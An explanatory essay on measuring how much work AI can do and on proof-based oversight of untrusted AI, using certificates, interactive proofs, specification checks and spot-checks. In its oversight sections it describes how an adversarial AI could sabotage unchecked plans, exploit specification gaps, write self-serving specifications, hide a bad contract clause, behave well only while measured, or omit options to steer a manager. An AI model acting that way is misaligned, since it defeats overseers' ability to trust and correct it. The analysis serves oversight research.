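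Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already decided what to do and gathered most of the material. Even a perfect score would therefore show that AI can carry out many specified tasks, not that it can do the whole job.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 larger projects, worth $144,000 in total, that freelancers completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human graders at the Center for AI Safety compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, or about 38. When the index came out eight months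 earlier, the best system had succeeded on 2.5%, or six.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results with rubrics based on what they expect of a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI ability, and none met the standard for an employee.

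Rubrics give partial credit, but employers often can't use partial work. If a research plan meets two-thirds of the requirements but asks the wrong question, someone has to write it again. So a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work at Epoch. Partial credit is one reason AI can score well on a rubric and still finish only a sixth of freelance projects to a professional standard.

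Some newer benchmarks deliberately leave out much of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of economic output. They drew their own 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on these tasks. Choosing fields this way is sensible for comparing the best models, but measuring how much of all work AI can do requires the broad sample they reject.

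### Data from work and the long tail

As firms use AI for real work, they collect records that could help train it. The economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia examine the consequences in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, doing any task produces data that make machines better at that task.

More data helps less and less. Suppose quadrupling the data for a task lets a machine do twice as much of it, and machines already handle both billing and scheduling. If billing has four times as much data, machines are twice as productive at it, so it costs half as much. The effect of this depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

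If the elasticity is 1, the economy uses twice as much billing as scheduling. Billing then collects new data twice as fast, but it started with four times as much, so scheduling catches up in relative terms. If the elasticity is 3, the economy uses eight times as much billing, and billing pulls further ahead. The dividing line in this example is an elasticity of 2. Machines eventually take over every task if the elasticity is below that, but if it is higher, they may concentrate on the tasks with the most data and leave some others to people permanently.

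Data from one task can also help automate similar tasks. Billing records might help automate insurance claims, and claims records might help automate fraud detection. If such chains connect all tasks, every task is automated in the long run, whatever the elasticity.

Even then, it takes a long time. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so it shrinks by the same proportion each time the elapsed time doubles. If people still do 40% of tasks after 10 years and the share falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, they would do 20% after 40 years and 10% after 160. If the share halved every 10 years instead, it would be 5% after 40 years. In the model, people keep the remaining tasks because computing costs money and machines aren't yet efficient at them, not because machines can't do them.

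People still have work in the tail, but their pay does not necessarily rise. When automation eventually reaches every task, wages in the model rise at first and then stagnate. The slow decline also assumes a fixed stock of machines. Farboodi and her co-authors find that if the economy keeps building more machines, growth explodes but wages still stagnate in the long run.

The model measures data by how much of a task people and machines do, but for judgment, slow feedback is also a problem. A clinic that opens a new site once in ten years produces few records, and nobody knows for years whether each decision was right. That would place such decisions far out in the tail, unless AI can learn the necessary judgment from other work. There is some evidence that it can. When Tong and colleagues trained their judge only on computer science papers, it also got better at predicting citations in mathematics,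 physics and other fields, gaining between a third and a half as much there as a judge trained on all the fields.

*No Last Mile*, which expects a lasting need for people to evaluate AI systems and keep their rubrics up to date, estimates that this maintenance will occupy 5% to 7% of all labor in the long run. Its formula for the share is

*γδ* / (*γδ* + (1 − *α*)(*r* + *δ*)),

where *δ* is the fraction of the AI's codified knowledge that goes stale each year, *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when this knowledge grows by 1%, *r* is the interest rate, and 1 − *α* is the weight of labor in ordinary production. With *γ* = 0.05, *δ* = 0.2, *r* = 0.05 and 1 − *α* = 2/3, the share is 5.7%. If half the knowledge went stale every year, it would still be only 6.4%. Faster change therefore creates little extra work in this model. The result also depends on the assumption that only people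 can do the maintenance. If AI could revise rubrics as well as people can, the need for maintenance would remain, but it would no longer guarantee anyone a job.

### How long taste will stay scarce

In *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) argues that many people use "taste" for whatever AI can't do yet, so the word's meaning shifts whenever AI improves. Su accepts that a few people with exceptional taste will become more valuable than ever, but thinks that nearly everyone else overestimates their taste, which is probably no better than AI's. Two findings support the point about overestimation: the language specialists did no better than chance, and the Microsoft staff couldn't predict which website features would work. Neither finding shows that AI does better in a typical office job.

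Jaffe and Sherburn's measurements could mean that AI research will soon need little human taste. When they put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large research projects as in their small, quickly scored tasks.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects the opposite outside programming. He argues that AI can't get good at most work without practice, and that the records it would need don't exist. For example, the internet is full of advice on raising money from investors but has hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Programming is different because the code that people post online is the work itself. Simulations don't solve the problem, because they would have to include the preferences of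 customers and rivals, which nobody knows until those people act. An AI that practiced only on its developers' tests would improve at little besides those tests.

Most of the evidence so far fits Reed's account better than the idea that taste simply grows with general ability. AI leads where it gets quick scores or has thousands of past results to learn from, and it trails experts in picking research proposals. Reed still expects AI to acquire that judgment as firms use AI and share the results with its developers. How long that takes depends on how soon results arrive, which could be after a few weeks for a website and ten years for a hospital.

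### Good judgment that nobody can check

A track record can show that an AI has good judgment even when no one can check a particular decision. Suppose 80 of an AI's last 100 suggestions for a clinic's appointment system turned out to be right, compared with 60 of a physician's last 100. The clinic should follow the AI, but it can't tell in advance which of the AI's next 100 suggestions will be wrong.

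A record is useful when the next decision resembles the earlier ones and their results came in quickly. It is much less useful for the plan to open a second site, because the AI has no record of such decisions at this clinic and its success with appointments may not carry over. Wen and colleagues' system lost 13 percentage points just by moving from published methods to unpublished ones. A record also can't rule out that an AI behaves well only while people are measuring it.

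Asking an AI for its reasons may not make its decision checkable. Wen and colleagues also trained their model to write out its reasoning before each answer, and its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% when it gave only the answer. They think the reasoning it learned from was poor, because it came from a model that could hardly do the task. Tong and colleagues' judge gives reasons and is still accurate, but its reasons can be hard to check. In one case, it predicted that a paper on an optimization method would get more citations than one on training data, on the grounds that optimization methods stay useful for longer. A reader may find that reason plausible but can't confirm the prediction without waiting for the citations.

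Comparing an AI's judgment with experts' opinions can't show that it is better than theirs. Suppose the experts behind a benchmark chose the better proposal in 77% of cases. An AI that always chose the better one would agree with them only 77% of the time and score lower than an AI that copied their mistakes. To find out which AI was better, someone would have to carry out the proposals on which the first AI and the experts disagreed.

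Some questions may never produce a result to check a judgment against. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for the kind of argument used in philosophy and in planning for future AI, where practical feedback is often missing. Such tests can show which models argue better by the test writers' standards, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a model's next argument is sound.

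An overseer could have a second AI judge the first, but Catalini, Hui and Wu would no longer call that human verification. The overseer would then have to trust the second AI, whose judgment is no easier to check. Better measurement helps more, as genetic evidence does in choosing drug targets. A judge model that is right 80% of the time makes it easier to choose well, but the person who signs off on the second site still has as little proof as before.

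## How far proof-based oversight reaches into a job

For some decisions, an AI can supply the missing proof along with its answer. Under proof-based oversight, a person accepts an AI's output only if it comes with a certificate or if the AI passes a round of questions that would almost certainly expose a false answer. The person doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it works. How much of a job this covers depends on what the proofs are about.

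### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a clinic has to fill a doctor's afternoon. A long appointment is worth 3 points to patients and a short one is worth 2. At most four appointments fit, and at most three of them can be long. An AI proposes three long appointments and one short one, for a total of 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11 points.

The clinic can see at once that this plan fits. To find out whether another plan would score more, it could go through all 14 possible plans, but a hospital with thousands of appointments couldn't do that. Instead, the AI supplies two numbers, 2 and 1, which mathematicians call multipliers. The clinic multiplies the limit on all appointments by 2, multiplies the limit on long ones by 1, and adds the results:

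2 × (long + short) + 1 × long ≤ 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11.

The left side equals 3 × long + 2 × short, which is any plan's score. So no plan within the limits can score more than 11, and the AI's plan is the best.

The clinic's check works however the AI found the multipliers, and whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. If it had offered 1 and 1, the right side would have been 7, but the clinic would have rejected the proof because the left side, 2 × long + short, is less than the score. In larger problems the multipliers sometimes prove only that the plan is close to the best, and the AI then needs a longer certificate.

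Suppose short appointments are really worth 4 points to patients. The certified plan then scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 13, while four short appointments would score 16. The proof is still valid because it is about the points the clinic wrote down, but the specification was wrong, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that. For the same reason, experts had to vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could rely on the proof.

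### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train AI models to supply a proof with each answer. The model has to convince a verifier, which is a fairly simple program that people write and analyze in advance:

1. The model receives a question and gives an answer.
2. The verifier asks the model follow-up questions, which it may choose at random so that the model can't prepare for them.
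3. The verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

The verifier has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that some honest model could get every correct answer accepted. Soundness means that, for every question, the verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, even from a model with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. A student using a model that scored 90% on an algebra test has no such assurance about the particular answer they need.

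Amit and colleagues demonstrated the method on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and a model can prove this with the numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must therefore divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both 30 and 42.

They trained small models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

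| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the steps for finding them | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier in this experiment can't accept a wrong answer, but it also rejects correct ones. More than a third of the answers from the model in the second row were correct but came without a valid proof, and a user who insisted on proofs would have had to discard them. Soundness only prevents false answers, so an AI can still refuse to answer or pretend that it can't find a proof.

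Developers train today's leading models with similar verifiable rewards. This verifier needs no answer key, so it can also check every answer that people receive after training.

Each skill needed its own model and verifier. In theory the method could cover many more tasks, because interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But someone first has to define what counts as a correct answer and build a verifier to check it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-built verifiers.

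### Proving that a prediction is nearly as good as possible

Many useful answers are predictions, which can be good without being exactly right. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who tries out a seller's AI model. Suppose a clinic wants to predict missed visits and finds that a seller's model is 80% accurate on the clinic's records. That accuracy could be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the patients are.

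In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues call their solution PAC verification, after the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. The seller has to prove that no rule of an agreed kind would do much better than the one being sold.

Suppose the agreed rules all predict a missed visit when the patient booked more than a certain number of days ahead, and the seller's rule uses 10 days. In 10% of visits, the seller's rule is wrong because the patient booked 10 days ahead or less and didn't come. In another 10%, it is wrong because the patient booked further ahead and came. A longer cut-off would still be wrong about everyone who booked 10 days ahead or less and didn't come, while a shorter one would still be wrong about everyone who booked further ahead and came. Every cut-off is therefore wrong at least 10% of the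 time, so the seller's error rate of 20% is at most twice the lowest possible under the agreed rules. The clinic can check the two percentages on a sample of its own records.

With more complicated rules, checking can take much less data than learning. If the rule has a separate cut-off for each of 10,000 groups of patients, learning takes on the order of 10,000 records and checking on the order of 100, ignoring constant factors. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of rules for which checking takes about as much data as learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the data a checker needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the complexity of the rules.

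A checker can also get an untrusted AI to do expensive labeling. Suppose the clinic needs labels for 1,000 X-rays, and a specialist has already read a random 60 of them. The clinic shuffles these in with the rest and has the AI label them all. If the AI mislabels more than 5% of the X-rays, the chance that it labels all 60 correctly is below 5%.

In these methods, the AI that supplies the proof may have to answer each customer's questions separately. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes that need for many learning methods. The developer publishes one certificate, and each clinic checks it against its own patient data. These learning methods run a series of queries on the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Going from 10,000 queries to a million multiplies the data needed for learning by about 10, but the data needed for checking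 by only 1.5. Checking still takes about as much computing as the original analysis.

Goldwasser and colleagues hope such proofs will also make some scientific studies easier to verify. If a study reports that accordion players get more cancer, for instance, a proof could show that age and other recorded factors don't explain the pattern better, though it couldn't rule out a factor nobody recorded.

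People must first agree on what to predict, which rules to compare, how to count errors and how much worse than the best rule a model may be. The clinic's error rate counts false alarms and unexpected absences equally, although an unexpected absence may be much worse. A seller can prove that a model predicts missed visits nearly as well as possible, but can't prove that predicting them will help patients.

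### What a proof adds to the chance of success

Suppose a project at the clinic has a 0.6 chance of addressing the right problem, a 0.8 chance of having the right specification and a 0.9 chance of correct execution. If these are independent, the project succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43.

A proof that made correct execution almost certain would raise the chance of success only to 0.48. The clinic would gain more by improving its chance of picking the right problem from 0.6 to 0.7, which would raise the chance of success to 0.50 even without a proof. As in O-ring production, perfecting one part of the work does little to fix weaknesses in the other parts.

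The 0.9 is for an AI that makes honest mistakes. An adversarial AI, meaning one that works against the people it is supposed to serve, might sabotage almost every plan that nobody can check. If only 5% of its unproved plans were sound, the project would succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.024. Requiring proofs would raise that to 0.48, a gain of about 46 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the honest AI.

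The multiplication is exact even if the steps aren't independent, provided 0.8 is the chance that the specification is right when the problem is right, and 0.9 is the chance of correct execution when both are. The riskier assumption is that the 0.8 stays the same when the AI is adversarial. An honest AI usually fills gaps in a specification sensibly, but an adversarial one looks for gaps to exploit. In the doctor's afternoon, any plan with three long appointments and one short one scores 11, whoever gets them. The AI could give all the long appointments to healthy patients and still prove that its plan is the best. If only 40% of the clinic's specifications could withstand that kind of search, the chance of success with proofs would be 0.24 instead of 0.48.

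An AI that has to prove its answer is the greatest common divisor can't choose among answers, because only one is correct. When many answers meet the specification, the overseer can take some of the choice away from the AI, for example by having a receptionist decide instead of the AI which patients get the long appointments.

### Where harm can enter

Someone overseeing an untrusted AI often cares less about whether a project succeeds than about whether it does damage. Proofs can cover most of a job's value and little of its danger, or the reverse. Suppose an AI sets the drug pumps for patients whose treatment a physician has chosen, and also prepares the budget for a second clinic. The percentages are invented.

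| | Drug pumps | Budget for a second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can prove | Every setting is within the prescribed dose | Every total follows from the assumptions |
| Share of the job's value that the proof covers | 10% | 70% |
| Share of the expected harm that it prevents | 90% | 5% |

Most of the value of the treatment lies in the physician's choice of drug, but the AI could kill someone by setting a pump wrongly. The budget is mostly calculation, but the clinic could go bankrupt if the AI is wrong about patient demand, and nobody can prove its assumptions about that. Someone who measured coverage by value would think the proof for the budget was seven times as useful as the proof for the pumps, but the proof for the pumps is much more important for oversight.

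To estimate coverage by harm, an overseer can list the ways the AI could cause damage, estimate the expected damage from each, and add up the damage that proofs would prevent. The list has to include ways around the proof, because a proof about the pump's settings doesn't help if the AI can also change the pump's software. Making the list takes judgment, and an overseer who leaves out a danger will overestimate the coverage.

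Whether value lies in judgment or execution therefore doesn't determine how useful proofs are for oversight. Nearly all of a job's value could come from judgment while nearly all of its danger came from execution. Proofs would then make the AI much safer to use without making the results much better.

### When AI also writes the specification

So far, people have chosen the problem and written the specification. If an adversarial AI writes the specification too, it can write one that favors the plan it wants. It could value short appointments at 2 points, knowing that patients would value them at 4, and then prove that its plan is the best under those values. If only 5% of its specifications were right, the project would succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.03, even if every proof were valid.

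An honest AI can also write a specification that is too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that weak or empty specifications can pass a verifier without capturing what the program should do. For example, a plan that books no patients satisfies the rule that no doctor may be in two rooms at once. And if the same AI writes the specification and carries it out, one misunderstanding can affect both, so the result will match the specification and nobody will notice the problem.

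If the AI also picks the problem, the clinic can spend a year on appointments when it needed more nurses, even if the specification and the execution are both perfect. Usually that is only a waste. It is more dangerous when the project gives the AI new powers, as when the AI recommends a payment system that it would then run. A certificate can't show that the AI chose the right problem, because there is no agreed statement of what makes a problem the right one. The overseer has to compare the AI's suggestion with other options, including ones the AI didn't mention.

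### Checking a specification against what people want

Several research groups are trying to catch wrong specifications before anyone relies on them. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this is difficult because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they may want to keep one of the 2s or neither.

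People aren't reliable at spotting such mistakes by reading. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automatic check found the gap by altering correct results and seeing whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

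*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI models. One translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, because a model that has read the request tends to interpret the specification as matching it. The other compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation showed that the specification described removing the last.

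The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Its score for each language was the average of the share of right specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it caught. It scored between 88% and 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both the request and the specification. The advantage may not last, because a version of the method gave the strongest of four judge models almost no benefit over a single call with the same hints.

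In Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, the method accepted 91.7% of the right specifications and caught 94.5% of the wrong ones. All 182 wrong specifications in the Dafny tests had passed Dafny's own verifier. If the clinic's specifications are right 80% of the time and the check works equally well on them, it accepts

0.8 × 0.917 + 0.2 × 0.055 = 0.745

of them, and about 98.5% of those it accepts are right. With the right problem 60% of the time and proven execution, the chance of success rises from 0.48 to 0.59. That is a bigger improvement than the proof of execution made with an honest AI, though the clinic has to rework or recheck a quarter of its specifications.

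The real benefit would probably be smaller. Amster and colleagues took most of their examples from textbook programs and competition mathematics, and made most of the wrong versions by altering correct ones. An adversarial AI would instead look for errors that the judge overlooks. The method also checks a specification only against the written request. If the clinic's manager wrote that short appointments are worth 2 points, the translation would match the request, and the check would not reveal that patients value them at 4.

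In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), an AI writes the specification separately in two formal languages, and a program accepts the specification only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. This is stricter than taking the most common of many attempts. In one case, 8 of 30 attempts contained the same error and only 5 were correct, so taking the most common would have selected the error. Agreement between two languages is better evidence, but an AI that misunderstands the request itself can make the same mistake in both.

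### Proving limits instead of worth

An overseer doesn't have to specify everything that makes a plan good. The clinic could require proof only that a plan gets every urgent case seen within two days, stays within the budget and doesn't use patients' bank details. Such limits are often easier to write than a full account of what patients need, and the clinic can reuse them for many projects. They also suit an overseer who mainly wants to prevent harm. A plan can meet every limit and still be useless, but the clinic will usually find that out without serious harm.

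Proving that outputs stay within set limits is the most promising way to extend proofs to work whose value is hard to specify. It works best when a computer can test each output against the limit, but many important limits, such as not giving harmful advice, depend on human opinion. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how the owner of an AI model can prove to an auditor how often the model meets such a standard.

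Suppose the auditor wants to catch claims that are off by 5 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor would need to rate about 400 conversations without the owner's help. With that help, the auditor still has to collect about 400 conversations, but the owner rates them and the auditor rates only about 20.

This assumes that both sides give the same ratings. If they completely disagree about 2% of conversations and agree about the rest, the auditor has to rate about 500, which eliminates most or all of the saving. If they disagree about 2.5% or more, the guarantee disappears, because an honest disagreement could look like a false claim.

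A proof about how often an AI does harm is also weaker than a proof about each output. If an AI gives disastrous advice in one conversation in a million, its average will look excellent. An adversarial AI could wait for a case where the damage would be worth it to the AI.

### Splitting judgment into small steps

A large judgment sometimes consists of many small ones that a person could check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies proofs for work that repeatedly relies on human judgment. The AI reports what a person would say at each step, and the checker consults a real person about only a few of them.

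Suppose an AI reads 1,000 comments from patients and reports that 700 complain about waiting times. If no more than half actually do, the AI must have mislabeled at least 200 comments. A person who checks 20 random comments has about a 1% chance of missing all the errors (0.8^20). If the AI had reported 501 complaints, a single error could have changed the conclusion that most patients complain about waiting times, and the person would have had to read nearly all the comments to find it.

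Chen and colleagues prove that this works in general when a small fraction of wrong judgments would not change the final answer. Because later questions may depend on earlier answers, the AI first has to send a fingerprint of all its answers, which makes it hard to change them once it knows what the checker will ask. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every task. If any one wrong judgment could change the final answer, the checker has to verify them all.

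This restriction is serious because one bad part can ruin a lot of expert work. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless reviewers but not with an AI that hides one bad clause among 100. If five people judged each clause, the AI could hide the bad one by misreporting only 3 of the 500 answers. To have a good chance of finding one of those 3, the checker would need to verify well over 100 answers, which is more work than reading the contract once.

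The people who do the spot-checks make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the classical theory assumes a checker who carries out every check exactly. More checking can make up for random mistakes. If the person reading patients' comments overlooks 30% of the wrong labels, they need to read about 30 comments instead of 20 for the same assurance. But if the AI learns which errors people always overlook, reading more comments won't catch them.

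A trained AI could eventually check each step. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how to train a checker that rejects an argument in ordinary language at its first wrong step. The strongest guarantee covers any argument, however misleading, provided the problems come from the same source as those in training. This guarantee requires a standard for what counts as a correct step, and people judging an expert's work often disagree about that standard.

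### Leaving the choice to people

People can keep choosing the problem and approving the specification while AI does the rest. They will often choose badly, but seldom on purpose. An overseer who fears sabotage may therefore prefer a person's mediocre choice to an AI's, even if the AI's choices are better on average.

Suppose a project on the right problem is worth $100,000 and one on the wrong problem is worth nothing. People pick the right problem 60% of the time, so their choice is worth $60,000 on average. An honest AI picks it 80% of the time, but there is a 3% chance that the AI is adversarial and picks a harmful project. Leaving out the harm, the AI's choice is worth 0.97 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $77,600, which is $17,600 more than the people's choice. People should let the AI choose only if a harmful project would cost less than about $587,000, because a 3% chance of losing that much cancels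 the $17,600 gain. That condition could easily hold when a company chooses which feature to add to its website, but it might not when a hospital chooses who controls its payments.

People can stay in control of formal specifications without reading them. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that shows users concrete examples and lets them say whether each is what they want. It picks examples for which the AI's candidate programs give different results. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, the user might have to decide whether a number that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the result. In a small experiment with 15 professional developers, the system raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. But if all the candidate programs are based on the same misunderstanding, their results won't differ because of it, and the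 user won't be shown an example that reveals it.

An AI can similarly influence a choice without making it. If it gives the clinic's manager three ways to improve appointments but leaves out the best one, which involves nurses, the manager makes the final decision but can't choose the best option. The manager can guard against this by talking to patients and staff before reading the AI's list.
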